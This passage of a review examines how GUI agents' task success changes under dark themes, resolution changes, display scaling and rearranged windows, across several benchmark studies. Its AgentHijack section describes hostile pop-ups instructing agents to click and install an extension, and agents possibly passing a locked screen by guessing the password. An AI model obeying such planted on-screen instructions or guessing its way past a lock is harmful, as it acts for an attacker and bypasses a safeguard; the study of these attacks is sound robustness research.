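| 480×320 | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

The dark theme lowered the agent's success rate by 1 percentage point at 480×320, 2 points at 1280×720, and 63 points at 1920×1080. In the other three appearances, success was highest at the highest resolution, but in the dark theme it rose from 47% at the lowest resolution to 61% at the middle one, then fell sharply at the highest.

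A standard measure of contrast on web pages is the ratio (L₁ + 0.05)/(L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio ranges from 1 for two identical colours to 21 for black on white. It depends only on the two colours, so it's the same at every resolution. If the dark theme's colours made the controls unreadable, the agent should have failed at 1280×720 as well.

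The large screen can't be the whole cause either, because the agent did well at 1920×1080 in every other appearance. The failure occurred only when the dark theme was combined with the high resolution.

One possible reason is that software often shrinks a large screenshot before the model reads it. Shrinking blends thin strokes with the background, so pale grey text on dark grey might be readable at 1280×720 but fade at 1920×1080. Contrast would then be part of the cause, but only in combination with size. Controls also take up a smaller share of a larger screen, which may make faint ones easier to overlook. One screen of the dark theme might also have a fault that appears only in a wide window, such as a menu in the same colour as its background.

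These explanations predict different results in experiments that would be easy to run. If shrinking is responsible, larger text should restore the score at 1920×1080, and success should decline gradually at resolutions between 1280×720 and 1920×1080. A layout fault would more likely cause a sudden drop at one particular width. The contrast explanation is easy to check because the colours are in the configuration files. The sample calendar settings in the paper put near-black text on white, which works out to a contrast ratio of about 15, while the pale grey borders have a ratio of about 1.5. Ullrich and colleagues don't report the ratios for the dark theme.

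### Two different scores for the default theme

UI-TARS-1.5-7B's default score is 41% in the theme comparison but 69% at 1920×1080 in the resolution comparison. Ullrich and colleagues do not explain the difference or state the resolution of the main runs.

A different resolution is unlikely to be the reason, because the default score was at least 48% at all three resolutions, well above the 41%. The main dark-theme score of 5% is also close only to the 6% at 1920×1080, which suggests the main runs used a similarly large screen.

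A different selection of tasks comes closer to the reported 69%. In one chart, the researchers leave out every task that an agent never solved in any version, and they may have done the same here. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored zero on four of the fifteen tasks in the default version, including duplicating a calendar event and forwarding a message. Leaving out those four would raise its average from 41% to about 56%. It solved two more tasks, adding a calendar event and removing a to-do item, in only about one run in twenty, so it might never have solved them in a short experiment. Leaving those out as well would bring the average to about 67%.

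This reconstruction is a guess, but it would also explain why the relative drops in the two experiments are so similar. The dark theme lowered the default score by 36 percentage points, or 88%, in one experiment and by 63 points, or 91%, in the other. Tasks that the agent can't solve in any theme shrink the drop in points but not the relative drop, so the relative drop is the better summary here.

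### Loops and visits to the wrong app

Ullrich and colleagues also counted action loops, which they define as stretches of a run in which the agent repeats an action or short sequence of actions. Most loops repeated a single action, as when GPT-4o clicked the same element over and over in one run. UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 2.2 loops per run in the dark theme, compared with 1.2 in the default theme and about 0.9 in black and white. Kimi-VL, however, looped slightly less often in the dark theme, 1.2 times per run instead of 1.4.

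Part of the increase reflects the higher failure rate. Across the study, agents averaged 1.5 loops in failed runs and 0.2 in successful ones. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had followed those averages, a fall in success from 41% to 5% would have raised its loop count by about 0.5. The actual rise was about 1.0, so its failed runs probably contained more looping in the dark theme than in the default theme. The agent could have kept missing a control, leaving the screen unchanged, or clicked accurately without noticing the result.

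In the dark theme, UI-TARS-1.5-7B opened an app irrelevant to the task in 50% of runs, compared with 5% in the default theme. Ullrich and colleagues call this "intent misunderstanding". The label fits poorly, because the instruction and all the text in the apps were the same in both themes. The agent more likely understood that it needed the calendar but misread or missed the link to it.

The apps share a start page, and a problem on that page could account for many of the failures. An agent that can't reliably open the right app will fail at nearly every task, however well it reads the calendar or the shop. The results for altered descriptions fit this explanation. When the apps had long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B went to the wrong app in 31% to 37% of runs, and its success rate fell to between 19% and 23%. If the start page is the main problem, the 5% result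 under the dark theme reflects one badly rendered screen more than a general inability to use dark interfaces. A breakdown of where each run first went wrong would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 0.71 invalid actions per run in the dark theme, the lowest of the eight app versions, compared with 2.12 in the default theme. The researchers had to translate the model's native commands into those of BrowserGym, the software that connects agents to the apps, and the model's most common invalid actions included "finished" and "wait". A model that loops until it reaches the step limit will rarely issue "finished", so the lower count fits that pattern and isn't a sign of better behaviour.

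These counts suggest that the agents misread the screen and made strange plans as a result. They don't prove it, because Ullrich and colleagues did not compare each click with the position of the correct control.

### The fall from 63% to 4%

The study's best-known result is that Kimi-VL's average success ranges from 63% to 4% depending on the version of the apps. The low end comes from changes to the apps' wording rather than their appearance. Over all fifteen tasks, Kimi-VL's best score was 29%, in the black-and-white theme, and its worst was 2%, both in German and with adversarial descriptions. Across the four appearances, its scores ranged from 12% to 29%.

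The headline figures are higher because they leave out the tasks that Kimi-VL never solved in any version. The ratio of 63% to 29% is close to 15/7, which implies that seven of the fifteen tasks remained. The filter is defensible, since a task that an agent always fails can't reveal any difference between versions. But readers will probably take 63% as the agent's success rate on all the simple tasks, which was 29%.

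Kimi-VL's highest and lowest scores over the fifteen tasks differ by 27 points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 to 11 points, depending on the number of runs, so the versions clearly mattered, though somewhat less than the 27-point gap suggests. Results for single tasks are much noisier. For example, Claude forwarded a message successfully in 22% of runs with the default descriptions and in 100% with the long ones, and it's hard to see how wordier descriptions would help with that task.

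Ullrich and colleagues offer a second measure that uses all the runs, not just the extremes. For each task, they compare the standard deviation of outcomes within one version of the apps with the standard deviation across all versions. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the overall standard deviation is more than twice the one within versions. They conclude that testing in a single version overestimates reliability.

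The direction of that result follows largely from arithmetic. With equal numbers of runs per version, the overall variance is the average variance within versions plus the variance of success rates between versions, so it can't be smaller than the average within versions. The size of the gap is more informative. If the overall standard deviation is twice the within-version figure, the overall variance is about four times as large, and about three-quarters of it comes from differences between versions. For these three agents, then, the version of the app mattered more than chance differences between runs of the same version. But like the headline range, this measure combines themes with languages and misleading text, so it can't show how much of the variation is due to appearance.

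### Image templates that fail in dark mode

An older kind of software automation shows more clearly how a dark theme affects a system that relies on stored images. *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a person carrying out a task once and then repeats it on request. No AI model runs during the repetition, so the tool isn't a GUI agent in the usual sense. But it still has to find each button again, and the researchers logged how it did so.

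For every recorded click, the tool saves a picture of the 96 by 96 pixels around the target and a larger picture of 240 by 160 pixels. During replay it looks for the small picture near the original location. If that fails, it searches the whole monitor for the larger one. If both fail, it clicks at the recorded position, which it stores as a fraction of the monitor's width and height.

The matching normally uses a correlation score. The program subtracts the average brightness from the stored picture and from a patch of the current screen, giving T′ and I′, and then computes

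R = Σ T′I′ / √(Σ T′² · Σ I′²)

An R of 1 is a perfect match, and the tool accepts any score of 0.92 or higher. Brightening the whole screen evenly leaves R unchanged. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of I′, so a perfect negative of the original scores −1. A dark button with light text still scores far below 0.92 against a light button with dark text, even though real dark modes are not exact negatives.

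Song and colleagues replayed three tasks on one Mac, in Apple's Notes app, NetEase Music and the messaging app WeChat. They ran each task three times in each of four conditions, which gave 39 clicks per condition.

| Condition | Small picture matched | Larger picture matched | Recorded position used | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (light) | 74.4% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Dark mode | 0.0% | 5.1% | 94.9% | 9 of 9 |
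| Zoom within the app | 76.9% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 9 of 9 |
| Different starting screen | 74.4% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 9 of 9 |

In dark mode the small pictures never matched, and the larger ones matched for two of the 39 clicks. The tool made the other 37 clicks at their recorded positions. This worked because dark mode moved nothing and the test used the same computer and a similar window layout, as the tool requires. Like the blind replay scripts, the tool would fail if the buttons moved.

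The perfect completion rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Song and colleagues report runs that finished without an error, whereas OpenApps checks the final data in each app. Their tool can check a click by looking for the picture of the next target or by confirming that the picture of the current target has gone. In dark mode, the tool would normally fail to find the next picture even after a correct click, and the current picture would seem to have gone even if the click had done nothing. Song and colleagues don't report which checks, if any, applied to each click in dark mode.

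This kind of matching tolerates little change in size, so the 76.9% match rate under zoom suggests that the zoom was slight or didn't resize most of the clicked controls. The result therefore doesn't contradict the losses at 70% browser zoom in GUI-Perturbed.

AppAgent-Claw failed in dark mode because the screen no longer resembled the stored example, and contrast had little to do with it. The tool would presumably have matched its pictures well if Song and colleagues had recorded the tasks in dark mode. A vision-language model generalises far better than a tool that matches stored pictures, and at 1280×720 UI-TARS-1.5-7B read the dark theme almost as well as the light one. But a model trained mostly on light interfaces could have a milder form of the same weakness, so dark themes could cause trouble even when a person can read their text easily.

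### High-contrast accessibility themes

No published study appears to have tested GUI agents under a high-contrast accessibility theme. These themes, which operating systems offer to people with low vision, replace a program's own colours with a few strongly contrasting ones, often with light text on a black background. If agents struggle with dark themes because of low contrast, a high-contrast theme should help. If they struggle because the screens look unlike their training data, a high-contrast theme could hurt performance at least as much as an ordinary dark theme.

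The black-and-white theme in OpenApps is the nearest substitute for an accessibility theme, and its results are mixed. In the main comparison, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 42% in black and white and 41% in the default theme. In the resolution experiment, it scored 5 to 11 points lower in black and white than in the default at all three resolutions. Although this drop is consistent, the number of runs is unknown and each gap is small enough to be partly chance. The theme is also limited to six purpose-built web apps, whereas an accessibility theme imposes its colours on software designed for a different palette, which can make icons vanish or remove the shading that marks a selected item.

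*Affora* (2026) tested a wider range of looks, with five interface components in sixteen themes and six layouts. The agents succeeded in every run, including those with extreme themes. But even the agent that read screenshots received a numbered list of possible targets, much as in Set-of-Marks. The paper warns against extending the result to agents that must find their targets from raw pixels, which a change of colours is most likely to affect. Wu and colleagues include a disturbance that recolours web page text to lower its contrast, whereas an accessibility theme raises contrast.

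Accessibility research has so far focused on other settings. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) list high-contrast settings among the aids that blind and low-vision people use, but they tested agents only under normal conditions, with a keyboard and no mouse, and with a screen magnifier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of 60 everyday Windows tasks under normal conditions, 41.7% with the keyboard alone and 28.3% with the magnifier. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 20% under normal conditions and none in the other two.

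Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues set the magnifier to 150%, which they describe as minimal. At that setting, a full-screen magnifier shows about 44% of the desktop at a time, so an agent has to move the view to find controls that would otherwise be visible. The 50-point drop therefore reflects hidden content as well as a changed appearance. It still shows that a setting many people depend on can disable an agent that handles the ordinary desktop well. A high-contrast theme would be simpler to test because it leaves the whole desktop in view.

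## Changed screen resolution in the AgentHijack study

Software often shrinks screenshots before the model reads them, because large images take more computation to process and model providers limit image size. This may be why UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed in the OpenApps dark theme only on the largest screen. *AgentHijack*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested agents on whole desktop tasks using shrunken screenshots. The success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell by half, though the cause is less certain.

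### From the screen to the screenshot and back

If the control program shrinks a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot to 1280 by 720, a 24-pixel-wide icon becomes 16 pixels wide. The model picks a point in the smaller picture, and the program multiplies both coordinates by 1.5 before it clicks. A 10-pixel error in the smaller picture becomes a 15-pixel error on the real screen. That is enough to miss the icon even when the model aims for its centre, because the edge is only 12 pixels away.

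If the program doesn't convert the coordinates, a click meant for (960, 540) lands at (640, 360), which is 320 pixels too far left and 180 too high. The error grows with distance from the top left corner. A menu at (60, 15) would probably still open, since the click lands at (40, 10), but almost nothing else in the window would respond correctly.

A change of resolution can hurt an agent by removing detail, exposing a conversion bug or changing the layout. Lost detail should produce misses scattered close to small targets. A missing conversion shifts every click towards the top left corner, and better vision wouldn't fix it because the fault is in the software around the model. The layout changes only when the number of pixels on the display itself changes. On a lower-resolution display, the agent may have to scroll or open a menu to find a button that used to be in view.

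### How AgentHijack disturbs OSWorld tasks

AgentHijack applies nine disturbances to the 369 OSWorld tasks, producing 3,321 disturbed tasks. Five affect what the agent sees: pop-ups, a change of resolution, stray marks, subtitles and a second program's window. Two interfere during the task, by adding an accidental click or minimising every window. The last two cut the network connection or lock the screen before the agent starts. Agents work from screenshots alone, normally at 1920 by 1080.

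Of the changes in AgentHijack, only the change of resolution resembles an appearance change, and only to a limited extent. The software resizes the ordinary screenshot, by default to half its width and height, while the desktop stays at 1920 by 1080 with its windows in place. On a real 960 by 540 display, a 24-pixel icon would still be 24 pixels wide and much of the desktop would not fit. The resized screenshot shows the whole desktop, with the icon shrunk to 12 pixels. The test therefore covers lost detail and coordinate conversion but not layout.

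The researchers also tried scaling ratios of 0.75 and 0.25, which give images of 1440 by 810 and 480 by 270 pixels. At the smaller size, the 24-pixel icon shrinks to 6 pixels. They report that success falls as the disturbance becomes more severe.

### Success rates on half-size screenshots

The table gives success rates for all nine agents, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Half-size screenshot | Pop-ups |
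|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 11.69% (−52%) | 10.28% (−58%) |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 14.32% (−36%) | 15.51% (−31%) |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20% | 10.03% (−38%) | 13.09% (−19%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99% | 6.38% (−42%) | 1.86% (−83%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 6.98% (−14%) | 5.20% (−36%) |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 4.82% (−10%) | 1.44% (−73%) |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24% | 3.68% (−13%) | 0.86% (−80%) |
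| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 2.54% (−40%) | 1.41% (−67%) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97% | 1.64% (−59%) | 0.77% (−81%) |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 12.5 percentage points on the half-size screenshots, UI-TARS-72B-DPO lost 8.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 4.6. Shrinking the screenshot hurt the two older UI-TARS models more than pop-ups did, but pop-ups hurt the six general-purpose models much more.

But these pop-ups are unusually hostile. The software draws a 960 by 540 pixel window, a quarter of the screen, onto the screenshot, with an instruction to click a given point to install an extension. The design comes from earlier research on attacking agents. A general-purpose model that tends to follow instructions wherever it finds them could fail here even if it reads the screen correctly.

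Low starting scores limit what can be concluded from the lower half of the table. GPT-4o's fall from 5.38% to 4.82% amounts to about two tasks out of 369. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about six tasks, a large relative drop that could partly be due to chance. The researchers sampled the models' answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6) and report no repeated runs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score fell by the equivalent of about 46 tasks, from 89 to 43, which is far too many to be due to chance.

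The agents were also weak for their time. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading systems had reached about 60% on OSWorld by late 2025. The best now score above 85% on the repaired version of OSWorld. A tight step limit, which the AgentHijack paper gives as 10 steps in one place and 15 in another, probably lowered its scores. When an agent can complete only the shortest tasks, the experiment reveals little about how resolution affects longer ones, where the agent has more chances to accumulate missed clicks but also to recover from them.

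Some of the remaining score may not come from working clicks. When AgentHijack locked the screen before the task began, UI-TARS-1.5-7B still scored 10.48% without being given the password in its prompt. Those points may come partly from OSWorld tasks that are impossible by design, where the right response is to give up, and partly from guessing the password, which was "password". If an agent can score about 10% this way, the half-size screenshots removed 12.5 of the 13.7 points that UI-TARS-1.5-7B earned by using the desktop, or 91%. The same calculation gives a 62% loss for UI-TARS-72B-DPO, which scored 9.42% on the locked screen. The halving in the table may therefore understate the damage considerably.

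### Whether the software converted the clicks

A failure to convert click coordinates would also produce a near-total loss. The AgentHijack paper's published procedure for this disturbance only resizes the image, and the paper describes no step that converts the clicks back. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) shows agents a 1920 by 1080 desktop at 768 by 432 and states that its software maps screenshot coordinates to desktop coordinates before acting.

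The models differ in how easily this step can go wrong. According to PyPI's *gui agents* page, which documents the Agent S framework, users should treat the answers of UI-TARS-1.5-7B as pixels on a 1920 by 1080 image and those of UI-TARS-72B as points on a 1000 by 1000 grid. The middle of the screen is always (500, 500) on the grid, so the program needs only the desktop's size to convert it. In pixels, the middle is (960, 540) on the full screenshot and (480, 270) on the half-size one, so the conversion also depends on which image the model was given. The conversion package for UI-TARS models, also on PyPI, takes the original image's width and height as inputs. If a developer supplied the half-size image's dimensions by mistake, every click would land at half the correct distance from the corner.

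UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost more than UI-TARS-72B-DPO, as we would expect from a conversion bug. But UI-TARS-72B-DPO has ten times as many parameters and may just be better at reading small controls. The general-purpose models were prompted to write Python code that clicks at coordinates taken from the screenshot, and the prompt didn't include the size of the desktop. Unless the AgentHijack software rewrote the coordinates in that code, those models' clicks would have landed in the wrong place however well they read the image.

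Other evidence suggests that conversion worked, at least for UI-TARS. The researchers describe performance as declining gradually with severity, whereas a missing conversion would badly hurt performance even at a ratio of 0.75, where a click meant for the middle of the screen would land 240 pixels too far left. However, their description covers four kinds of disturbance together. The paper also shows a run in which a fine-tuned version of the model clicked accurately on shrunken screenshots. In the example of failure, the original model's clicks "deviate from the target positions", but the researchers use the same words for stray marks and subtitles, which don't resize anything.

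Lost detail is therefore the likelier explanation for the UI-TARS models, but it remains a weak one as long as the conversion step is undocumented. Plotting the intended targets against the actual clicks would show whether a conversion is missing, because every click would then be off by the same factor.

### Reinforcement learning in disturbed environments

The researchers also propose AgentHijack-Agent, a more robust agent with two parts. The first is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that succeeds. The second is an "onlooker" that watches the screen for changes.

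The training method extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The model tries a task four times in parallel, each time with a randomly chosen visual disturbance. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of 1 for an answer in the wrong format. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its actions, is

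A = (r − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If one attempt succeeds and three fail, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. In that case the method replaces one failure with a stored success from an earlier attempt at the task.

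The onlooker compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a one-sentence summary, which helps the agent notice changes that it did not cause. Before the task starts, the onlooker also checks for a locked screen or a lost connection and asks for a repair if it finds either. By default, the agent and the onlooker are the same model, which Hugging Face's *AgentHijack Agent* page confirms for the trained weights it distributes.

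| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AgentHijack-Agent | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.21% | 27.80% | 3.59 |
| Pop-ups | 10.28% | 21.51% | 11.23 |
| Locked screen | 10.48% | 20.15% | 9.67 |
| Half-size screenshot | 11.69% | 12.53% | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning for robustness raised the agent's score on half-size screenshots by 0.84 points, or about three tasks, which is well within chance. The agent improved more on undisturbed tasks, so the drop in score from shrinking the screenshot grew from 12.5 points to 15.3.

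The design of the remedy helps explain this. Training can teach an agent to ignore a pop-up because the rest of the screen is still legible, but it cannot restore detail that resizing has removed. The onlooker cannot help much either, since nothing unusual happens between one small screenshot and the next. Results improved on the locked screen because the onlooker could request a repair, but it could not request a sharper picture.

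Comparing attempts within each group may have made the problem worse. If one attempt runs with a harmless subtitle and another on a half-size screenshot, the second is more likely to fail even when its plan is equally good. The formula then discourages the actions in the second attempt, so part of what the model learns from shrunken screens could be noise. Comparing attempts under the same disturbance would avoid this, but it would produce more groups in which all four attempts fail.

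Even the larger gains may come partly from training on tasks that also appeared in the test. The researchers drew the 128 training tasks from AgentHijack itself and do not describe excluding them from the evaluation.

### Real displays from 1024 by 768 to 4K

Cristescu and colleagues at UiPath, an automation company, changed the display resolution in tests on their benchmark, UI-CUBE. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date from a calendar, and 90 complex ones that imitate business software. Five agents attempted the tasks at 1024 by 768, 1920 by 1080 and 4K (usually 3840 by 2160). Three of the five are versions of UiPath's own agent that use the same component to locate controls but different models for planning.

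| Agent | Simple tasks: 1024×768 | Simple: 1920×1080 | Simple: 4K | Complex tasks: 1024×768 | Complex: 1920×1080 | Complex: 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% | 13.4% | 26.9% | 14.9% |
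| UiPath with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 17.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |

On simple tasks, Claude lost 51.5 percentage points between the smallest display and 4K, and OpenAI's agent lost 55.9. These results are more informative than AgentHijack's because the agents started near 90%, which left room for a large drop. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the losses to grounding errors, in which agents misjudge where elements are, and which were more common on larger screens.

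On complex tasks, by contrast, four of the five agents did best at 1920 by 1080, and Claude did equally well there and on the smallest display. A larger screen shows more of a form or table at once, which reduces scrolling, and at 1920 by 1080 this apparently outweighed the disadvantage of smaller targets. The evidence is weaker here because the percentages are consistent with 67 tasks rather than the benchmark's 90, so the 10.5-point gain for the GPT-5 version is a difference of seven tasks.

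Planning also seems to affect how well an agent copes with a change in resolution. The three UiPath versions share a grounding component, yet their relative drops on simple tasks between 1024 by 768 and 4K were 54% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43% with GPT-5 mini and 27% with GPT-5. A stronger planner may detect that a click did nothing and try again, or it may describe the target more precisely. It may thus be that most failures at 4K start with grounding errors and that the planner determines how many of those errors the agent recovers from.

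The study cannot separate the three causes either. On a 4K display, each control fills a quarter as much of the screen as it does at 1920 by 1080, the layout may spread out, and there are further effects if the model's provider shrinks or converts the image. AgentHijack is a useful complement because it removes pixels without changing the layout or each control's share of the picture.

### Small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro

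ScreenSpot-Pro is the standard test of grounding on large screens. It contains 1,581 screenshots with instructions, from 23 professional applications on three operating systems, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) notes that such screens often exceed 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives hit rates for several recent models that answer from the full screenshot.

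| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, all targets | Text targets | Icon targets | ScreenSpot-v2, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.1% | 82.4% | 50.2% | 95.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 62.9% | 78.3% | 37.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7% | 74.5% | 38.2% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.8% | 76.0% | 28.3% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.8% | 69.8% | 20.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.7% | 64.8% | 25.3% | 91.8% |

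All six models hit more than 90% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2, which uses ordinary phone, desktop and web screens. On ScreenSpot-Pro they hit 50% to 70%, and icons account for much of the difference. This comparison isn't a perturbation study, because no task appears at two resolutions. The icons in engineering drawing software are also harder to interpret than a shopping basket icon, whatever their size.

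Letting the model look more closely greatly improves accuracy, which suggests that size is a major part of the problem. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method in which the model inspects selected parts of the screen before it answers. The method raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons from 14.1% to 40.6% in computer-aided design software and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software.

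Scores have risen quickly with such methods. In September 2025, *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (2025) found that models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro families performed poorly on professional screens. By October 2026, GPT-5.5 with the staged cropping of *GUI-Lens* had the highest score in a comparison in *MHVF* (2026), at 87.9%. Much smaller models, including GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with zooming, had also reached about 80%. A current agent that crops its screenshots should therefore handle a 4K screen far better than the agents in UI-CUBE did, although a higher hit rate on still images doesn't guarantee the same improvement over a whole task.

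To find out how much a model needs to zoom in, Liu and colleagues cropped screenshots around the target in steps, down to about 3% of the original area, and recorded when a miss became a hit. Cropping turned 24.1% of the misses into hits and only 1.3% of the hits into misses. In the cases that became hits, the target filled a median of 0.32% of the view at the first successful crop. Cropping further eventually lowered accuracy because it removed the surroundings that help identify the target.

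A 24-pixel icon fills 0.028% of a 1920 by 1080 screen and 0.007% of a 4K screen. To make it fill 0.32% of the view, the model would need to crop to about 566 by 318 pixels, or 2% of the 4K screen. The 0.32% is a median, so half of the rescued targets needed more. It may also be somewhat optimistic for real use, because Liu and colleagues centred each crop on the correct answer. That would help a model that tends to click near the middle of an image, even if it didn't see the target any better.

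Adding pixels without changing the view helps much less. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) enlarged crops threefold by interpolation, which adds no detail, and UI-TARS-72B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 2.4 points. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that raising the input resolution above 1080p did not help its models and sometimes hurt them slightly. A screenshot can be too coarse, as in AgentHijack, but once it is sharp enough, the target's share of the picture seems to matter more than the number of pixels.

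### Advice on screenshot size and display scaling

When Anthropic released its first computer-use tool in October 2024, it advised developers not to send screenshots larger than 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 800 pixels, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) explains why. Claude 4.6 models accept images of at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. Anthropic's service silently shrank anything larger, so the model gave coordinates for the smaller image while the developer's program expected coordinates for the original. Anthropic calls this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

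Under those limits, a 1024 by 768 screenshot passes through unchanged, while 1920 by 1080 and 4K screenshots both shrink to about 1430 by 804. A 24-pixel icon would reach the model at 24, 18 and 9 pixels respectively. If similar limits applied to the Claude agent in UI-CUBE, its scores of 89.0%, 73.5% and 37.5% on simple tasks would closely track the icon's size. Some of the drop could still come from the kind of conversion error Anthropic describes.

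Claude Opus 4.7 has a higher limit of 3.75 million pixels, which would leave the icon about 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen. Anthropic recommends 1280 by 720 for the 4.6 models and 1920 by 1080 for Opus 4.7, and warns against going below 960 by 540 because small controls lose too much detail. AgentHijack's default disturbance uses exactly 960 by 540, and its most severe setting has a quarter as many pixels. The study therefore tests lower resolutions than a developer following Anthropic's recommendations would use.

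According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the current version of the tool no longer silently shrinks oversized screenshots. The service rejects them, and the developer must resize them and scale the coordinates back. The model can also request a region of the screen at full resolution, and this feature is now on by default. For desktop work, the documentation still suggests a resolution of 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 720.

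Display scaling also makes targets larger, and Anthropic recommends it for very high-resolution screens, but it can cause another conversion error. On Apple's high-density displays, a screenshot often has twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system, so an unconverted click lands twice as far from the corner as it should.

No published study appears to have varied display scaling alone, though the experiment would be simple. A 4K display at 200% scaling has the same layout as a 1920 by 1080 display at 100%, with each control drawn at twice the width and height. When screenshots from both are shrunk to 1280 by 720, a standard button is 67 by 20 pixels in each, and the model receives nearly the same image. An agent that fails at 4K with 100% scaling should therefore recover almost completely at 200%. If it didn't, the problem would probably be in how its clicks are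 converted.

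## Moved icons and rearranged windows in OSWorld, B-MoCA and WinDeskGround

Two experiments from April 2024 found that GUI agents perform much worse after everyday changes such as moved or stacked windows and rearranged phone icons. XLANG Lab ran one on the OSWorld desktop, and Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) ran the other on Android phones in *B-MoCA*. *WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) found that several models click accurately on a screen with a dozen windows, as long as nothing covers the target.

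### Window position, size and clutter in OSWorld

XLANG Lab chose 28 OSWorld tasks that agents handled relatively well and tested OpenAI's GPT-4V with Set-of-Marks on them. This agent solved 11.8% of the full benchmark but 50.8% of these tasks. At the start of each task, the researchers moved the program's window, shrank it to its minimum size, or opened unrelated programs and maximised them.

| Change | Success rate | Fall, percentage points | Relative fall |
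|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | | |
| Window moved | 36.5% | 14.3 | 28% |
| Unrelated programs maximised | 25.4% | 25.4 | 50% |
| Window at minimum size | 15.0% | 35.8 | 70% |

In the accompanying text, the researchers give drops of 60% to 80%, which don't match the success rates in their own chart.

Inaccurate clicks are unlikely to explain most of these losses, because the numbered boxes of Set-of-Marks move with the controls. However, a window at minimum size hides many of its controls, and a maximised program covers everything behind it. An agent could undo either change with one extra step. The researchers observed that agents could switch between windows to some extent but failed to maximise the one they needed and got stuck on other things, which is mainly a planning failure. Elsewhere in the study, inaccurate clicks were the most common error, occurring in more than 75% of 550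 failed runs that the researchers examined across several settings.

The agent solved about 14 of the 28 tasks in the original layout, 10 after the window was moved, 7 with unrelated programs open and 4 in the smallest window. With so few tasks, the drop after moving the window could be due to chance. Even if the agent lost four tasks and gained none, McNemar's statistic would be (4 − 1)²/4, or 2.25, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance. The drop in the smallest window is significant for any combination of lost and gained tasks that would produce it.

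The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the losses. XLANG Lab sampled the model's answers with considerable randomness and doesn't report whether the 50.8% comes from the same runs it used to choose the tasks. If it does, part of each drop would have occurred even with the windows unchanged, because the selection favoured tasks on which the agent had been lucky. But this would not explain why the agent did much worse in the smallest window than in the moved one.

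### Moved icons on Android phones

B-MoCA has 131 everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or opening a settings page. Lee and colleagues built 45 configurations of an Android emulator, 35 for training agents and 10 for testing them. The configurations differ in icon position, icon and text size, wallpaper, language and device type. The devices include four Pixel phones and a tablet. Some configurations also use a dark theme.

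The main agents received a text list of the controls, taken from Android's own record of the interface, instead of an image of the screen. They answered with the number of a control. Lee and colleagues ran three models on all 131 tasks in three of the test configurations.

| Configuration | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with every needed app on the home screen | 55.7% | 39.7% | 36.9% |
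| Icon positions and sizes changed | 48.9% | 31.3% | 19.3% |
| Icon positions, sizes, wallpaper and language changed | 42.8% | 25.5% | 16.8% |

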